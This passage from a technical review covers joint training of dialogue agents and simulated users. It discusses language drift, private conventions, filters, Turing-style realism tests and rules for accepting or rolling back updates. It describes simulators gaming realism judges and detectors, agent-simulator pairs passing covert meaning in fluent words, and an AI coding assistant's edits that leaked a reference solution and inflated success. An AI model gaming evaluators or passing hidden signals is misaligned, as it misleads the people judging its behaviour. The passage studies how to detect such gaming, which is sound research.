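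Other experiments in the paper show how updating a simulator can go wrong. When Lu and colleagues stopped the cycle after 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 steps and continued with ordinary joint training, the English began to deteriorate immediately while the German kept improving. So a pair that has stayed close to human language for a long time can still drift once the cycle stops. Resetting the students to the original model every round didn't work either, because the task score soon stopped rising. Drift still appeared around rare words, in messages such as "a man that the datawall of the datad."

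These were small networks that exchanged one message per game. The method has an obvious counterpart for conversation. A copy of the simulator would train with the agent for a while, and the simulator would then briefly imitate the copy. Lu and colleagues left more complex dialogue to future work.

### Changing only part of the simulator

An early experiment with full conversations shows how much it can matter which part of a model's output is trained. *Offline-to-Online Co-Evolutional User Simulator and Dialogue System* (Chi, Zhuang and colleagues, 2022) trained a booking agent and a simulated user together, both based on a small version of GPT-2. At each turn, the model generated an interpretation of the conversation, then an action such as "request the address", then the sentence itself. Reinforcement learning could be applied to all three or only to the action.

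The table gives the percentage of successful dialogues. In the first test, the agent talked to the simulated user, and in the second it responded to recorded human turns.

| What reinforcement learning updated | With the simulated user | On recorded human turns |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70.5 | 69.8 |
| Agent only, user frozen | 78.2 | 77.4 |
| Both, taking turns | 78.6 | 77.2 |
| Both at once, all three parts | 72.3 | 76.5 |
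| Both at once, actions only | 82.6 | 79.0 |

Updating only the simulated user's actions gave the best result in both tests, while updating everything was worse than keeping the user frozen. Actions-only joint training beat a frozen user by 4.4 points when the agent talked to the simulated user it had trained with, but by only 1.6 points on recorded human turns. Much of the apparent benefit probably came from the agent and simulator adapting to each other.

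This pair shared a reward for completing the task and didn't collapse, unlike Wang and colleagues' shared-reward pair. Several differences could explain that. Each side also received its own reward for useful turns, such as answering a question correctly. A program checked success against the user's goal, so the pair couldn't raise its score by impressing a judge. Training penalized both sides for writing improbable words. Without the penalty, success with the simulated user fell from 82.6% to 80.6%.

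*EAU* changes the simulated user's settings but not its weights. While an agent learns by reinforcement learning, a coding assistant (Claude Code) periodically reads the conversations and training logs and edits the training program. The simulated user is a set of explicit rules with probability ε and a language model otherwise. The assistant can change ε, the rules, and the language model's prompt and temperature, as well as the agent's rewards and training settings.

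In one test, the agent had to write a Python function by questioning a simulated colleague who knew the solution. A 4-billion-parameter agent succeeded 60.0% of the time after training with EAU, compared with 43.9% for the best earlier method and 20.0% for ordinary reinforcement learning. On τ²-bench the gain over ordinary reinforcement learning was much smaller, from 18.5% to 21.5%.

The paper's records suggest that the changing user wasn't the main reason. In the two full runs the researchers analyzed, ε stayed at 0.5 throughout, and the assistant undid many of its other edits. When the assistant let the simulated colleague reveal three facts per reply instead of one, the colleague gave away the reference solution. When it made the colleague volunteer information more often, success rose while the agent's question rate fell from 40% to 26%, and the researchers concluded that the higher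 success masked the drop in questions. One clear improvement came from repairing a faulty counter that had kept 41% of conversations from finishing. In a separate test without the assistant, an equal mix of rules and language model gave 21.3% success, against 20.0% for the language model alone, a difference within the noise.

Even so, editing settings has an advantage over updating weights, because a developer can read and reverse every change. EAU also limits the assistant to a set range for each setting and blocks changes that make the task harder until the agent's recent success rate reaches 80%. That rule stopped four proposed changes. A developer could use the same safeguards without having an AI system make the edits.

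### Rewarding the simulator for matching recorded choices

A separate reward protects the simulator only if it measures how closely the simulator matches real users. In Wang and colleagues' telesales experiment, a language model judged realism, so the simulated customer could have learned to score well without behaving more like a real customer. Recommender system logs are a better source for the reward because they record what people chose.

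CoARS, the method in Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reinforcement Learning for Co-Evolving Agentic Recommender Systems*, trains a recommender and a simulated user together. The recommender suggests an item with a reason, and the user responds with an acceptance score s between 0 and 1. Let h be 1 if the suggestion is the item that the real person chose next, and 0 otherwise. Apart from a small adjustment for what similar people liked, the simulated user's reward is:

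R_user = (2h − 1) · (2s − 1)

Accepting the right item with a score of 0.9 gives a reward of +0.8. With a score of 0.2, rejecting the right item gives −0.6 and rejecting a wrong item gives +0.6. If the user accepts a wrong item, the program leaves that exchange out of training for both sides, because the person might have liked an item they never saw. As a result, the recommender gains nothing by persuading the simulated user to accept a wrong item, but the simulated user is also never penalized for accepting one.

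CoARS, which trains both the recommender and the simulated user, picked the right item out of 20 in 22% of cases for music, 26% for films and 35% for musical instruments. A method that trained only the recommender, using the same 8-billion-parameter base model, scored 20%, 17% and 22%. Freezing the simulated user within CoARS also made the recommendations worse in all three tests.

The evidence that the simulated user became realistic is weaker. The researchers showed it one item that the person had chosen and three that the person hadn't, and measured its decisions with an F1 score, which combines how many of the accepted items were right with how many of the right items it accepted. CoARS scored 0.30 to 0.38, compared with 0.15 to 0.27 for the method that trained only the recommender. But if the score was calculated on acceptances, as is usual, a user that accepted everything would get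 0.40. A simulated user can therefore help train a recommender and still be a poor model of people's choices.

CoARS also uses a reference model, but to rate text rather than to limit how far the learning model moves from it. A copy of each model is given the outcome of the exchange and rates the words that the learning model wrote. Keeping this copy frozen gave better recommendations in all three tests than letting it slowly follow the learning model (for example, 26.3% against 24.6% on films), which suggests that some part of the system has to stay fixed.

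Few other applications have such clear records of what the user should have done, but a developer can instead reward the simulator on many tasks at once. Before freezing MIMESIS, Phan and colleagues trained a single set of weights on all 24 tasks, each with its own reward. If a developer did the same during joint training, a convention that worked with only one agent would probably add little to the simulator's reward.

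### Filtering the conversations

The developer can also limit which conversations the agent or the simulator learns from. The strongest evidence for this comes from a different kind of joint training. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) studied a language model that invents short Python programs and learns to predict their output. A filter admitted a program to the training data only if it ran and gave the same output twice.

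With the filter, accuracy rose from 14% to between 67% and 71%, whichever reward the researchers used. One of those rewards measured only whether 16 attempts agreed with one another, without checking the true output. Without the filter, accuracy fell below 1% under every reward they tried, including one based on the true output. Many of the unfiltered programs had no single right answer, so the model learned nothing even from an accurate reward.

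The exception was a small artificial language where every valid program has exactly one output. There, the model kept roughly its original accuracy without the filter, as long as its reward used true answers. Using true answers in the reward was therefore enough to prevent collapse when the task ruled out ambiguous data, but the model improved only with the filter.

Accuracy was still 65% when the filter let in 20% of the bad programs, but only 0.4% when it let in 40%. A problem was visible in the training logs even at 5%, where the gap between how often the attempts agreed and how often they were right had grown from 0.16 to 0.44. Switching after 150 steps from a strict filter to one that let in 5% of the bad programs also reduced accuracy at step 500, from 69% to 48%.

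No program can run a customer's message to check whether it is right, so a filter for simulated users has to be cruder. Chi and colleagues discarded dialogues with long strings of repeated words or missing start and end markers, and training failed without this step. A stricter filter could also discard conversations in which the simulated user reveals something it was told to withhold, or the agent acts on information it was never given. In the hotel example, that rule would remove every conversation in which the agent booked a cheap room before the guest had mentioned a budget, so "Lovely" would never earn a reward.

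A filter can also remove realistic behavior. For example, a filter that discards every customer who contradicts an earlier statement would remove one of the 13 difficult behaviors that Phan and colleagues taught their simulator. Filtering out impossible conversations is safer than filtering out unusual ones.

### Combining the limits

No experiment described here compares all of these limits on the same task, and the limits differ in what they require and what they leave unprotected.

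| Limit | What the developer needs | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Separate reward | A judge of realism, or records of people's choices | The simulator learns to please the judge |
| Slower updates | A suitable rate, found by trial | Conventions form later in the run |
| Earlier partners | Stored checkpoints of both models | All the checkpoints share an error |
| Distance from a reference | A checkpoint fitted to people, or human data to mix in | The reference's own errors persist, and a strong pull holds back learning |
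| Only part may change | A simulator with separate parts or readable settings | The error is in the part that can't change |
| Filtered conversations | Rules that a program can check | Unusual but realistic users disappear |

The separate reward should come first, because it removes the simulator's incentive to cooperate with the agent in a private convention. The other limits mostly make such a convention slower or harder to develop. A penalty for moving away from a checkpoint fitted to people is a sensible second step, since a simulator fitted to human logs already provides that checkpoint. Wang and colleagues set the simulator's learning rate to a tenth of the agent's and updated it half as often. Those settings are a reasonable starting point, but they come from one telesales task.

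The developer should also train an agent against a frozen copy of the simulator, from the same starting checkpoints and for the same number of conversations. Otherwise, an improvement could come from extra practice rather than from updating the simulator, and the developer would have risked drift without any benefit.

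## Telling a more realistic simulator from one that has drifted

Suppose a developer updates the simulator, trains the agent further, and finds that the agent now does worse with the old simulator. The developer can't tell from this drop alone whether the new simulator is more realistic or has drifted. The new simulator may be closer to real users, and the agent may have dropped habits that worked only with the old one. Or the agent and the new simulator may have developed a way of talking that real users don't share.

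### A grid of tests

The developer can separate the two explanations by testing the old and new agents on the same new tasks with four partners: the old simulator, the new simulator, a held-out simulator fitted to human data, and a small sample of people. The held-out simulator should be fitted to conversations that neither training simulator has learned from, like the test-only simulator that Suh and colleagues fitted to later chats. The human tests can follow *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, where people played the customer and nothing else changed.

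The table shows success rates, in percent, for two invented updates. In both, the agent's score with the old simulator falls from 74 to 62.

| Update | Agent | Old simulator | New simulator | Held-out simulator | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | Old | 74 | 68 | 66 | 61 |
| Realistic | New | 62 | 80 | 71 | 67 |
| Drifted | Old | 74 | 60 | 66 | 61 |
| Drifted | New | 62 | 88 | 58 | 52 |

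In the realistic update, the new simulator withholds details until the agent asks, so the agent has learned to check them. The old simulator gives every detail at the start and often leaves when the agent asks again, so the agent's score with it drops by 12 points. The agent gains 5 points with the held-out simulator, which supports the update. It gains 12 with the new simulator, so some of its improvement is overfitting. That is a reason to stop training earlier, but not to undo the update.

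In the drifted update, the agent gains 28 points with the new simulator but loses 8 with the held-out one, so what it learned works only with the simulator it trained against. A developer who looked only at scores with the new simulator would prefer this update, because its score of 88 is higher than the other update's 80.

The old agent's scores help check the simulator. People succeed with the old agent 61% of the time, so in the realistic update the new simulator (68%) is a better match than the old one (74%). The drifted simulator's 60% is even closer, but only by coincidence, because the old agent fails there when it doesn't understand the simulator's private phrases, whereas people fail for other reasons. The developer should therefore also compare which tasks fail and why.

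If the held-out simulator was fitted to older logs, a lower score with it can also mean that the agent has become worse for newcomers but better for regulars. The human sample should include both groups, with a separate score for each.

### How many conversations the grid needs

For two success rates p and q, the number of conversations per agent that gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level is about:

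n = 7.85 · [ p(1 − p) + q(1 − q) ] / (p − q)²

| Difference | Partner | Conversations per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 74 to 62 | Old simulator | 230 |
| 66 to 58 | Held-out simulator | 570 |
| 66 to 71 | Held-out simulator | 1,350 |
| 61 to 52 | People | 470 |
| 61 to 67 | People | 1,000 |

The fall with the old simulator is the easiest difference to detect and the least informative. With 200 conversations per agent, the developer would probably detect it but miss the 5-point gain with the held-out simulator, and so might reject a good update.

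Comparing the two agents task by task reduces the number of conversations needed. Suppose the new agent succeeds where the old one fails on 15% of tasks, and the reverse happens on 10%. Detecting the 5-point gain then takes about 780 conversations per agent, one per task, instead of 1,350. Repeating a few tasks many times is a poor substitute for using many different tasks, because conversations about the same task tend to end the same way.

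A small human sample can only rule out a large loss. With 100 conversations per agent, the 95% interval for the difference extends about 13 points either way, so neither the 6-point gain nor the 9-point loss in the table could be distinguished from no difference. Side-by-side choices like those in Suh and colleagues' study need fewer people because each person makes several comparisons, but they measure preference instead of success.

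### Three kinds of drift

The grid shows whether a pair's success carries over to other partners, and tests of the messages themselves can show what went wrong. Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, trained translation agents under two constraints, one that kept their English probable and one that tied it to pictures, and the agents communicated best with both. Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, proposed measures for drift in structure, drift in meaning, and a new kind they called pragmatic drift.

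- For *structural drift*, the measure is a message's log-probability under a language model trained on human text.
- For *semantic drift*, as when "tree" comes to mean the ground, it is the log-probability under a model that also sees the picture.
- *Pragmatic drift* happens when the training partner takes a message to mean something that a person would not. The measure is the partner's success rate minus a person's.

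Their test was a game in which a speaker describes one of two similar pictures and a listener has to pick it out. The speaker and listener trained together, and then people took the listener's place for 400 rounds per speaker. In the table, log-probabilities closer to zero mean less drift.

| Speaker | Log-probability of message | Log-probability given the picture | Success with training partner (%) | Success with people (%) |
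|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions only, no reward | −8.6 | −7.7 | 77 | 78 |
| Tuned on reward | −442.0 | −279.6 | 82 | 62 |
| Tuned on reward, with a penalty for leaving the original model | −11.8 | −10.8 | 79 | 69 |
| Reward and captions together, captions weighted lightly | −18.1 | −19.7 | 94 | 71 |
| Frozen caption model, trained chooser | −10.2 | −8.8 | 92 | 81 |
| Frozen caption model, chooser that models the listener | −10.0 | −8.6 | 83 | 86 |

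The speaker tuned on reward alone produced messages like "it is camping camping", repeated at length, and any of the measures would have shown the problem. The two speakers at the bottom are harder to tell apart. Both picked from captions written by a frozen model and had nearly the same language scores, but one did 11 points worse with people than with its partner, while the other did 3 points better.

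The researchers then removed structural and semantic drift by letting the speaker choose only among captions that people had written for the target picture. When training updated only the part of the speaker that chooses the caption, the speaker succeeded 88% of the time with its partner and 92% with people. When training also changed how both sides processed the pictures, success rose to 96% with the partner and fell to 88% with people. In one round the speaker chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures. A person could only guess, but the partner had learned to take extra meaning from the caption. The 4-point fall with people could be noise, but the gap between partner and people grew steadily as training changed more of the speaker and partner.

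### Testing a simulator's messages

**Perplexity under a model of human text** is the easiest test to run. The developer computes it on the simulator's messages before and after the update, using a language model that took no part in training. A sharp rise suggests structural drift, but a small rise can be harmless. The best speaker in the table wrote less probable messages than the plain caption model, and people understood them better. A more realistic simulator may also have higher perplexity because people write fragments and make typing errors, so the developer should compare its perplexity with that of human messages on the same tasks. Perplexity can't detect a fluent message whose meaning has shifted, such as "Lovely" used to mean a budget under £80.

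An outside reader can catch many of those messages. The developer collects a few hundred exchanges in which the agent acted on something only the simulator was told. The reader, either a person or a model from outside the training system, sees what the agent saw and answers a fixed question, such as whether the guest's budget is low, middling, high or not yet known. If the agent books the right kind of room 90% of the time but the reader can identify the budget only 45% of the time, the simulator is passing the agent information that isn't in the ordinary meaning of its words. The question has to make the reader choose between possible meanings. Asking which picture "Mike has a hat" describes would have exposed the problem, but asking whether the sentence is true would not. The test misses conventions about anything the developer didn't think to ask, and a model used as the reader may misread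 messages the same way the agent does.

**Swapping partners between separate runs** doesn't depend on choosing the right question. The developer runs the same update twice with different random seeds, giving agents A and B and simulators A and B, and then exchanges the partners. Writing AB for agent A's success rate with simulator B, the loss from swapping is:

loss = [ (AA + BB) − (AB + BA) ] / 2

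If the original pairs score 88 and 84 and the swapped pairs score 66 and 62, swapping lowers the score by an average of 22 points. Each agent and each simulator appears once in the original pairs and once in the swapped pairs, so a more difficult simulator doesn't affect the result much. That makes the test cleaner than pairing a negotiator with a copy of itself, as Wang and colleagues did. But it requires a second training run, and it misses any convention that both runs develop. Shared conventions are a real risk when both runs start from the same checkpoint, because the easiest shortcut for one pair is probably the easiest for the other.

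### Whether a simulator passes for human

These tests look for drift. A common way to check separately whether the simulator has become more realistic is a Turing test, in which a judge sees a real and a simulated conversation and tries to pick the real one. The Turing distance is |p − 50|, where p is the percentage of correct picks. It is 0 when the judge is guessing and 50 when the judge is always right or always wrong.

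Some simulators now do very well by this measure. In *TRACER* (2026), annotators compared real and simulated versions of 500 sessions. They identified the real user over 98% of the time when a general language model simulated the user, 61.8% when the simulator was only fine-tuned, and 49.5% when it had the paper's full training.

A result near 50% can also come from a small or insensitive test. In *SWE-Together* (2026), four annotators made 312 judgments about simulated users of coding agents and mistook the simulated user for the real one 46% of the time. The 95% interval, 40.5% to 51.6%, includes 50%, and the paper calls simulated and real users generally indistinguishable. But the interval is also consistent with annotators being right 59% of the time, and detecting a 5-point departure from chance takes about 780 independent judgments. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) later found that the same simulator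 tended to reply passively throughout its sessions.

People may also be worse judges than language models. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 360 people tried to pick the real user's message from pairs, giving 600 judgments per simulator for each of two sources, chats and Reddit threads. On a subset of 50 users from each source, Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the real message at least as often as the majority vote of about six people in most comparisons. The chat results also show that a simulator can overshoot and seem more human than real users. People took the best simulator's messages for the real ones 57% of the time, 7 points above the 50% expected if they couldn't tell the two apart. Wang, Zhang and colleagues had capped the simulator's reward because early versions learned to overshoot in this way.

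A Turing test on pairs also can't detect a lack of variety, since a simulator that always played the same believable person could pass it. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) instead compared the distribution of about 1,000 real conversations with that of simulated ones on eight dimensions. The simulated users caused less friction than real users, which could make chatbots look better than they are.

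### Whether realism predicts results

*SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) tested simulators against people's ratings of assistants they had used. In 909 conversations, 107 people worked with nine assistants on mathematics problems or documents and then rated the assistants. Simulated users repeated the tasks, and GPT-4o rated the assistants in those conversations. The researchers computed the rank correlation between the two sets of ratings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

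| Simulator and task | Single conversations | 27 groups | Nine assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, standard prompt | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.97 |
| Mathematics, profile of the user | 0.36 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Documents, standard prompt | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.22 |
| Documents, profile of the user | 0.33 | 0.70 | 0.37 |

The paper's headline figures, 0.77 and 0.70, come from groups that each combine one assistant with one difficulty level or type of document. Agreement on single conversations was much lower, partly because people disagree too. In 35% of cases where two people worked on the same problem with the same assistant, only one reached the right answer. The ranking of whole assistants working on documents was poor, but people had rated most of those assistants almost equally. A simulator like this can find large differences between agents, but it can't replace people in a close decision.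 The simulators whose messages were most like people's were not always the ones whose ratings agreed best with people's.

In *CUEing User Simulators*, Kantharuban and Mueller (2026) found a sharper conflict between realism and results. They compared simulated customers with 483 human conversations on τ²-bench. The agent was always GPT-5.2, which succeeded with people 61% of the time. The table gives each simulator's Turing distance, as judged by a language model, and the difference in percentage points between the agent's success rate with that simulator and with people.

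| Instructions to the simulator | GPT-5.4 Mini: Turing distance | GPT-5.4 Mini: success error | Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite: Turing distance | Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite: success error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 44 | 9 | 38 | 21 |
| Evolved personas | 9 | 22 | 17 | 34 |
| Personas learned from sessions (CUE) | 18 | 9 | 14 | 12 |

The evolved personas, made with Chopra and colleagues' method, made GPT-5.4 Mini much harder to distinguish from a person but more than doubled its error in success rate. A developer who accepted updates on Turing distance alone would have chosen them. CUE, the paper's own method, did better on both measures overall, but in this test it had seen the human conversation it was replaying, while the evolved personas were based only on the task. Kantharuban and Mueller recommend measuring agreement with real outcomes directly. They also check whether the same tasks fail,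 and for the same reasons, which would expose the accidental match in the drifted update.

### When to accept an update and when to roll it back

The developer should write down the rule for accepting an update before seeing the results. Proving a gain of 5 points takes many conversations, so a practical rule is to require evidence that the update has done no serious harm. The thresholds here are suggestions that no experiment described here has tested.

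| Decision | Held-out simulator | People | Language tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | The 95% interval for the change lies entirely above −3 points | No clear loss | No clear rise in the reader's gap or the swapping loss |
| Roll back | The interval lies entirely below zero | Or a clear loss here | Or a private convention that changes what users get |
| Wait | Anything else | Too few conversations to tell | A rise that may be noise |

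With 530 conversations per agent, the realistic update gives a change of +5, with an interval from about −0.6 to +10.6, so it passes the held-out test. The drifted update gives −8, with an interval from −13.8 to −2.2, so the developer rolls it back. While waiting, the developer keeps the old agent in service and collects more test conversations without training the new pair further. The rule doesn't use the score with the old simulator, but a large fall in that score is a reason to read transcripts and check how newcomers fare.

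A rollback should restore both the agent and the simulator, because an agent that keeps its new weights will start the next run with the convention half learned. The same settings may well produce the same drift, so the developer should also change whatever allowed it, for example by giving the simulator a separate reward or a stronger pull toward its human-fitted checkpoint.

Test partners have to stay out of training, as the picture game shows. Lazaridou and colleagues trained a second listener once on human captions, then froze it. When they used this listener only for testing, a speaker's success rate with it was a good predictor of its success rate with people. The speaker trained on reward and lightly weighted captions succeeded 71% of the time with both the listener and people. When the researchers retrained that type of speaker with the frozen listener as its partner, it scored 80%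 with the listener but 68% with people.

A simulator can also learn to satisfy a judge of realism without sounding natural. *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural* (Gul, Laban and colleagues, 2026) rewarded a simulator for fooling a detector of simulated users. When the detector stayed fixed, the simulator earned the maximum reward within 75 steps by writing longer messages in fewer turns, but only 11.3% of its conversations then passed the paper's naturalness test. When the detector was retrained every 25 steps, 71.8% passed. With a language model as the judge, 14.0% or 24.5% passed, depending on how the model scored, compared with 42.0% for a simulator with no naturalness reward.

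Even the 71.8% depends on the choice of judge. A conversation passed if any one of three detectors classified it as real, and by that rule the simulator's pass rate rose from 68.2% to 71.8% during reinforcement learning. But when a separate detector was trained to recognize each version, the average probability it gave that a conversation was real fell from 25% to 9%. A developer should therefore train a new detector for each test and never use it as a reward.

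A held-out simulator also becomes a less reliable test when the developer uses it for repeated decisions. If ten useless updates each have a 2.5% chance of looking like a clear improvement, there is a 22% chance that at least one will. After several decisions, the developer should replace the held-out simulator with one fitted to new human data. Small losses can also add up. An agent that loses 2 points at each of five updates is 10 points worse, even if every update passed the test. The developer should therefore also compare each new agent with the agent from the original frozen run, using the same tasks and the same held-out simulator for both.
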